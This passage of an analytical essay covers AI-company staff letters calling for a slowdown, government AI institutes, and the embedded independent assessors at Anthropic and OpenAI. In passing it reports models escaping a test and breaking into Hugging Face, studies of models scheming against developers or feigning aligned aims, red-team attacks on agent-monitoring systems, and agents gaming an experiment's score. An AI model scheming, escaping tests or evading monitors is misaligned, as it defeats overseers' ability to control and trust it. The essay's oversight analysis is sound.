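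thezvi agreed with much of this and was sad that the opening sentence wasn't stronger, but thought that "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. "Pace" let people sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. This seems right, and it also limits what anyone can do with the letter. A senator who wants a pause can cite 1,134 insiders for the claim that we may one day need one. An opponent can reply, correctly, that many of the same insiders don't want one now.

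OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it was not a clear case of staff pressing their bosses either. Altman told reporters the day after its release that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at the two companies risked little by signing, although 267 people across the industry still chose to stay anonymous.

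Meta's signers had more to lose. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Mark Zuckerberg said on the day Meta's chief scientist signed that rival companies' talk was full of "doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta would be the best test of whether such a letter can move a reluctant employer, but 62 signatures with no threat attached were unlikely to change Zuckerberg's mind.

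### What the company leaders did next

Critics quickly objected. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Others suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the people in charge could just stop, since it was their company. That is a fair point to put to Amodei, but not to an ordinary engineer, who can't stop anything alone. According to the text, a company that stops alone also loses its place to one that doesn't.

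In Congress, Ted Lieu connected the letter with a bill for an AI "kill switch". The Trump administration had argued that international rules would hold America back against China. One of thezvi's readers thought the letter would therefore fail. This reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, and that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence either. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, strongly disagreed. This reader wrote that policymakers know they don't know what is important, so a credible public signal gives them cover to do more.

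Several leaders of AI companies then went further than the letter, which had asked for the option to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic.

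On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for success.

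Within about four months, the heads of two rival companies moved from wanting tools for a slowdown to arguing about how to measure one. Their employees may have contributed to this change, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

But OpenAI's leaders had supported the idea before the letter existed. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan for the company published on 8 June, called for coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted by The Decoder. Anthropic had argued that same month that the world lacked the tools to pace AI research. Leaders may therefore have mainly influenced staff, rather than the reverse, by making it easier for them to sign a letter that repeated what their bosses had already said.

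Other causes could also have produced both the letter and the later proposals. About a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed people across the industry. The first reason Amodei gave in September was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer, and he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) that this growth was a warning sign. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic only days earlier, and The New York Times connected the two events in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman and Brockman's proposal came less than a week after Axios reported that many employees at both companies thought their strongest models too unsafe to release.

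The companies had commercial reasons too. A company in the lead loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

The letter could still have mattered without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose each company would slow down if it expected the others to do the same, but none knows what the others will do. A public letter signed by chief scientists from several rivals gives each company more reason to expect that the others would slow down too. John Schulman, who had moved from Anthropic to Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing, saying that the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might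 be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, and in China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

This is probably the strongest argument that the letter had influence, and it depends more on who signed than on how many did. Twenty well-chosen signatures might have produced most of the effect, though the other 1,100 made it harder to dismiss those twenty as executives playing politics.

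### *We Will Not Be Divided*

An earlier, more specific letter from 2026, *We Will Not Be Divided*, backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures from Google and OpenAI staff. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the list had grown by the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter's title referred to the fear that the government would play the companies against each other. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down.

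OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of that first count. Altman said the agreement kept the same two limits, on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording would secure those limits, and a few days later OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans.

The signers either lost or got part of what they wanted, depending on how much one trusts that language. They did not keep the companies together, since OpenAI signed its agreement while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing. But OpenAI felt a need to present the agreement as consistent with the two limits, and then to strengthen it. The pressure to do so came from several sources, including the staff letter, angry customers and the press.

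In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief as individuals supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. The number of signatories matters less to a judge than to a newspaper, but a judge has a reason to read what experts say about whether current AI can safely choose targets or what it could do with data on millions of people. Technical knowledge is therefore more useful in a brief than in an open letter, though even here the employees needed a general understanding of AI rather than a discovery in alignment.

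In the terms used earlier, *C* was much higher in 2026 than it had been for Project Maven. In 2018 Google's employees were asking the company to give up one contract. Now they were asking it to risk a fight with its own government, just after the Pentagon had shown what it would do to a company that refused. The staff had also made no joint threat to leave.

### Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company"

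On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

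This was not a letter by staff, so the number of signers can't be given as a share of any natural group. The signers also couldn't hurt Anthropic by quitting, but they could damage its reputation when it was about to sell shares to the public. They targeted what Remmelt called perceived safety.

The statement also exposes a weakness in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employees provided 47% of that letter's launch-day signatures. They may be sincere, but a constituency that draws nearly half its members from one company will find it hard to act when that company is the problem. These employees know more about Anthropic than Pearl or Pinker does, but they also own shares in it and would have to criticise their friends. If more alignment researchers go to work there, letters about the whole industry may gain signatures, while letters about Anthropic may lose the most influential ones.

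### Whether anyone looked at the signers' research

When reporters explained why *Pacing the Frontier* mattered, they pointed to where the signers worked and how senior they were. The Next Web wrote that "the names are the story", and that the signers were the engineers and executives closest to the frontier, not outside critics. Nolan led with the number of employees, the four companies and the executives' titles. These reasons did not depend on whether a signer had published alignment research or how good it was.

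Scientific reputation counted for more in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Time named the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, and then Geoffrey Hinton, whom it described as widely acknowledged to be the "godfather of AI". Hinton had just left Google, so he had no employer to lend weight to the warning. Pearl was in a similar position in November 2026. But neither became well known through alignment research. Hinton is famous for his work on neural networks, and Pearl for his on probability and causes.

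An insider's employer is apparently enough to give their signature weight, while an outsider needs a famous research record. The comparison isn't clean, since the letters differed in wording and timing, and the most prominent insiders, including chief scientists Pachocki and Kaplan, also had strong research records. A proper test would show the same letter to different groups of readers, telling some about the signers' jobs and others about their papers.

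The quality of the signatories and their research could still matter in less visible ways. To sign as employees, people first had to be good enough for Anthropic or OpenAI to hire. If a letter made a specific technical claim, such as that a certain test can't detect a deceptive model, critics would examine the evidence, and bad research could embarrass every signatory. *Pacing the Frontier* avoided this risk by making very few checkable claims.

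This suggests that funding better alignment papers would hardly have improved the reception of any of these letters. Funding efforts to get more concerned people hired would have lengthened the lists, but not by much. Training another 100 alignment researchers, even if the companies had hired them all and every one had signed, would have raised the launch-day total from 1,134 to 1,234, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Washington would have noticed. The new researchers would have done more if each had persuaded a few colleagues, particularly senior ones.

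### When AI does the signers' work

thezvi urged employees to organise soon, because they will probably lose their leverage over time. Belfield had put their success down largely to scarce talent, and AI that can do research makes talent less scarce.

A toy example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally good researchers and needs all of them. If 10% leave, it loses a tenth of its research. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and the company needs only 50 people to direct them. If 10% leave, it loses no research, because 900 people remain to fill 50 places. The company would run short only if more than 95% left, so the staff would have to be about as close to unanimous as OpenAI's were in November 2023, when about 740 of 770 eventually signed the letter.

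The threat would also become less believable. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. A rival with its own AI researchers would have less reason to make such an offer, so *p* would fall along with *L*.

Real researchers are not interchangeable, though. If only a few people know how to direct the AI systems or check their results, those few could have more power than any employee has now, and they could use it without getting many colleagues to sign a letter. But the company would know this and have good reason to choose people it trusted not to use that power, so a worried alignment researcher who had signed several letters might not get the job.

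Inside knowledge may hold its value for longer. Having been an insider was enough to get Coxon the attention of Congress, even if someone else could have done the same job. But a company that needs fewer people will have fewer potential witnesses, and each of them will be easier to identify if something leaks.

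## Staffing records: experts for governments and independent assessors

If AI companies come to have fewer human witnesses, governments and outside assessors will need more experts of their own who can judge AI systems. Staffing records show how many such experts came from alignment research and what their employers wanted from them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, more than twice McAleese's outside estimate of 50. It says these staff came from companies, universities and non-profits, and that its policy and operations staff include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community.

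Five senior people listed by the institute had quite different careers. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, the method Bob works on in Wentworth's story. Chris Summerfield, the research director, is a neuroscientist from Oxford. Jade Leung, then the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Ian Hogarth, the chair, came from technology investing. Only Irving had spent most of his career on the kind of AI research that the alignment workforce does.

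Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had earlier advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI.

It is hard to tell how short of staff the institute is. In October 2026 its job board had eight listings, and at least four of them, including the one for research director, only invited people to express an interest. Eight openings would be few for an organisation of this size, and inviting interest in a post doesn't prove that it is empty.

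The pay is better evidence of how hard these people are to hire. In the advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the institute offered up to £145,000 at the most senior level, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The government was therefore willing to more than double its normal pay for someone with in-depth knowledge of frontier AI safety. Applicants also needed security clearance, which requires at least two years' residence in Britain. This rules out most of the world's alignment researchers, so a government can face a shortage even while the field is growing.

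### Washington, Brussels and an international report

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the American government. In 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it hired Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of safety. He still held that post when Transformer described the field's insularity. His hiring is probably the clearest case of a government choosing someone because of their career in alignment research.

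In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited reports that Chris Fall would become the center's director. Fall had managed government research as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, but he was not known for alignment work.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's count. That number includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so it isn't comparable with the British figure.

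Governments also use experts they don't employ. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The writers included Stephen Casper, an alignment researcher at MIT, and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety. Others were Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of many predictions of catastrophe, and Deborah Raji, who studies the harm that existing AI systems do. The alignment workforce supplied some of the writers, but the report's standing with governments owes more to Bengio's reputation and the range of opinion among the writers.

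### Where the independent assessors came from

Alignment researchers play a much larger part in independent assessment. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access to its internal systems, and a month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organizations grew out of work on alignment or interpretability.

METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate non-profit in December 2023. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research plan and found his first colleagues. Start-up money from donors concerned about AI also helped.

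Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce. Steinhardt is a Berkeley academic who co-wrote one of the field's early lists of research problems, and Schwettmann worked on interpretability at MIT. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

This is good evidence that the field has produced assessors, and Apollo's history suggests that producing them can require a training programme. But Hobbhahn was already doing safety research before MATS, and he is judging what he himself would have done without it. Someone else might also have started a similar organisation a year or two later.

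### What the assessors may see and publish

The agreements differ a good deal in what the assessors examine and in how much the company controls what the public reads.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it handles them | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories |
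| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm most facts that its employees provide |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
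| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some lessons |

METR has the widest access at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), its employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic decides whether information falls into a category it may redact. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

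Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company. They can study training data, test results and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. They may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She pointed out that employees help an assessor find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that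 it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI had to approve each person, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

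Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thought the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to the researchers who train the models. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but a government should not count it as an independent check the way it might count Apollo.

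Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. A worried employee can point an assessor towards a problem, but if the only evidence is what the employee knows, the public may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

### Results that depended on having the experts

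The clearest results so far come from people trying to defeat the companies' safeguards. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and had also found new vulnerabilities. The companies have far more staff than METR, but one or two skilled outsiders still found vulnerabilities worth fixing.

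Both tests used expertise that alignment research had built up. Redwood, for example, has worked for years on controlling models that may be misaligned. A good computer security specialist might have found some of the same holes, but one who had never thought about how an AI agent might try to hide its actions from a monitor would probably have taken longer.

METR's work on the speed of AI research had more effect on politics. Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found a true figure above two plausible. METR, which could read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's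 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In November METR published a fuller study. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. According to NPR, the findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

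A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the study. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the committee was right to look into them. But White refused to give the committee the unredacted text, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

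The study is a better example of an expert informing a legislature than of an expert changing a decision, because no law or halted release has yet followed from it. The committee's members could not have worked out the figure themselves, and without METR they would have had only Anthropic's "not yet". They now have to take METR's word for much of the evidence, so METR's honesty and competence matter more than they would if everyone could check its work.

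A smaller effect is on Anthropic's published claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report to match. If Anthropic made the revisions because of the review, an outside expert corrected the company's safety case, though the correction changed a document and not a model.

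Research quality matters directly in these examples because the research is the service the assessor provides. If METR had got the acceleration wrong, it would have misled the committee. METR needed people who could read a company's internal data and notice when a public statement was more reassuring than that data, but it did not need to have solved any part of the alignment problem first.

### What made these people credible

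Governments and companies seem to want different things from different experts. For senior government posts, policy experience and former employers count for a lot. When Leung stepped back, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanking her for building up the institute, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and setting up zones for AI infrastructure across Britain. He also praised her experience in AI safety but did not mention any publications. A minister is unlikely to discuss anyone's papers in a polite appointment notice, but the achievements he listed were in government, and a brilliant researcher might have been bad at all of them.

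For jobs below that level, the institute wants people who can do the technical work. In the research scientist advertisement, it asked for expertise in AI safety, model robustness and advanced AI architectures. The AI Security Institute advertised for a workstream leader to develop tests or safeguards, oversee research by outside groups, and build relationships with industry, universities and the security services. A person could probably learn to develop tests or safeguards by doing alignment research, even if that research produced no useful results, but building those relationships takes political skill.

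Published research seems to matter most for assessors. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 study of six frontier models, several of which could scheme against their developers when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Apollo later tested OpenAI's attempts to train this behaviour out, and OpenAI's July 2026 technical report on GPT-5.6 Sol included an assessment by Apollo. Apollo's papers led to this work with OpenAI, and OpenAI's firsthand experience of it presumably decided the matter when it chose assessors in November.

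Anthropic has published two of its criteria for evaluators. They need expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They also need to be independent, meaning they don't own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access alone is not enough and that reviewers need expertise suited to the system. She added that an expert who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

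Working at a frontier company can give people this expertise, because they learn how training runs work and which questions to ask. It may also make them somewhat less independent, because they may have friends there and own shares in the company. Irving, Leung and Christiano all worked at OpenAI, and METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies.

### A field that talks mostly to itself

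Outsiders may not trust even competent experts if they come from a small, close-knit field. Transformer described a community that trains its own researchers, publishes on its own forum and depends on a few donors with ties to effective altruism. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics used to be as suspicious of alignment as people are of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who study language also complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

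The worry has already affected one appointment. In March 2024, before Christiano's post was official, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The government still appointed him a few weeks later on the strength of his research, but that research did not settle the doubts of colleagues who distrusted his circle.

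Insularity can also make the research worse. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compared studies of scheming in AI with 1960s and 1970s studies that seemed to show apes learning language. In both fields, a small group of researchers who hoped for or feared a certain result risked reading too much into striking anecdotes. The lead author, Summerfield, was the AI Security Institute's research director, and he and his co-authors took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

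That authorship is also one of the better replies to the criticism. A government can hire Irving, who has spent years on alignment, and pair him with Summerfield, who came from outside the field and is willing to say its evidence is thin. The International AI Safety Report had a similar mix of writers. Governments could not assemble such a mix from a pool in which everyone came through MATS.

Researchers also have a practical defence. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The field was also tiny for most of its existence, which helps explain why its members know each other. Academics have become more interested, and Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

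The speed argument is convincing for publishing quickly, but not for exempting papers from hostile review afterwards. Hiring more people from the same few programmes would not fix that gap, because a hundred assessors with the same friends and funders can share a blind spot, just as a hundred company insiders can.

### Whether the assessors are too close to the companies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR's ties make it unfit to oversee Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works at Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accounting firm with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free access to their models, and that access could be worth millions of dollars.

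Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but Gyges noted that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspected that the money was always meant for METR, but could not prove it.

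A similar concern applies to people who move from companies into government. A regulator who used to work at OpenAI may find the company's reasoning natural, or hope to go back. Even an honest official who has spent five years among people who think a certain test is good enough will probably be slower to ask whether it is. Researchers have studied the same problem among bank examiners for much longer.

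METR's record partly answers doubts about its independence. It pointed out that "less than two" meant 1.97 and reported that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which an organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. According to the outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote those rules and can change them. Former employees may also be harsher on a company than strangers would be. Many of those who left OpenAI's safety teams, for example, had little reason to flatter it.

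The strongest practical reply is that banning people with company experience would leave governments with very few people who know how frontier models work. A larger workforce makes it easier to find experts without close ties to the companies. Suppose 20 people can do an assessor's job and 60% of them have a close tie to one of the companies. The remaining eight are enough for one team of six, so any second company gets a team with conflicts of interest or no team. If 100 people can do the job and the same share have ties, the remaining 40 are enough for six teams.

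METR is much nearer to the first case. Gyges put its staff at about 35, with only a few working on evaluations. Six people at Anthropic are already about a sixth of METR's staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Putting six people in each company would take 24, about two-thirds of METR's staff, and Anthropic alone employs thousands. The shortage is likely to get worse because the work is moving deeper into the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Following a model through months of training takes far more people than testing it in the weeks before release.

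Gyges's last objection is that METR has no legal authority, and adding assessors would not change that. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do. The company says it aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments took over the job, they would also have to find the examiners, and at present they would recruit from much the same group of people.

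## Experiments and usage data: people directing automated alignment research

The people who could examine AI companies may soon also find work directing automated alignment research. AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, and if they come to do most alignment research, someone will have to tell them what to work on and decide whether to believe the results.

Supporters of the readiness argument want the field to start training people now to direct automated alignment research. AI systems are taking over writing and running code faster than the other parts of research. That leaves people to choose the problems and judge the results, at least until AI systems can be trusted to do this too. Showing that they can be trusted also requires research that someone has judged. People mostly learn to judge research by doing it, which takes months or years. Once AI can do most of the work,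 companies may soon build much stronger systems, and by then it will be too late to start training anyone.

If this is right, a newcomer's early research is practice, and it can be worth funding even if nobody uses it. But the argument could fail if AI systems learn to choose and judge as quickly as they learned to code, if judging is easy enough for any competent engineer, or if people who start training today are already too late.

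### Why some results are hard to judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thought that people had a real chance of automating alignment research safely but could fail in many ways. One of the main difficulties is evaluating the research. You can check a piece of research by examining the work itself, or trust it because you trust the process that produced it, as most patients trust a doctor's training. Trusting the process is harder with an AI researcher, because people are doing the research to find out whether such systems deserve trust.

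Carlsmith distinguished empirical research from conceptual research. If an AI system proposes a training method that makes models lie less, a person can train a model that way and count the lies. But the system might also write a forty-page argument that a model trained this way will still be honest when it is powerful enough to take over from people. No safe experiment can test that directly, so somebody has to check the argument for mistakes. Experts already disagree about arguments like this when people write them. Carlsmith expected empirical work to be easier to automate, and hoped that automated empirical work would then help a lot with the conceptual problems.

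Capabilities research is easier to judge than either. A company can see whether a new model solves more problems or brings in more money, and it can try again if the model falls short. It may not be able to try again after wrongly concluding that a superintelligence is safe.

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute, argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AI agents doing it are not trying to sabotage anything. They considered a plan in which a company builds agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, confirms that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own aims, and then hands over more and more of the research. Because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly, errors would get past the human judges,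 and the company could end up with a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe.

Even a small error rate can undermine a safety assessment that relies on many findings. Suppose 10% of the AI systems' findings are wrong, and human reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones and accept all the right ones. About 1.1% of the accepted findings are then wrong. If a safety assessment needs 50 of those findings to be true, and the errors are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least one is false. With reviewers who catch 99% of errors, the chance falls to about 5%. So the readiness argument is strongest if training can raise the share of errors that reviewers catch from 90% to 99%.

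### How much research AI already does

Anthropic (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimated that Claude, working under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models rated the work, so the figure depends on their judgement of who was leading a task and could be much too high if they were lenient. The growth is probably more reliable than the level, provided the rating method stayed the same. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. The estimate covers all AI research and development, including capabilities work, so the share for alignment research could be quite different.

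Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on CORE-Bench in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In this test, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Reproducing a paper is mostly execution, but Anthropic also studied how Claude chose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the score both as picking a better step than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgement. These are different achievements, but in either case AI was improving at something the readiness argument leaves to people.

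METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which need human judgement least.

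Checking can become a bottleneck because everything else gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent checking results. If AI speeds up the other 80 hours of work tenfold, the project takes 28 hours, and checking takes up 71% of that. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than 20 hours unless checking speeds up too. This seems to have happened with code at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

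### Nine agents against two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced an experiment on a small version of the problem that human supervisors will face. In the experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. On the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better.

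The score, called performance gap recovered, compares the student with its teacher and with a copy of the student trained on the correct answers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

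Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid people in a later experiment, their attempt would have cost nearly as much, at $16,800.

The comparison favors the agents because the two researchers were tuning methods that other people had invented, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep ones that scored well by chance. Even so, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and luck probably doesn't explain most of it.

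Before the agents started, people chose the problem, defined the score, built three datasets and removed patterns that would have let the agents guess the answers. They also gave each agent a different, rather vague direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the agents do worse, because they rushed into full experiments without first testing the idea on a small scale.

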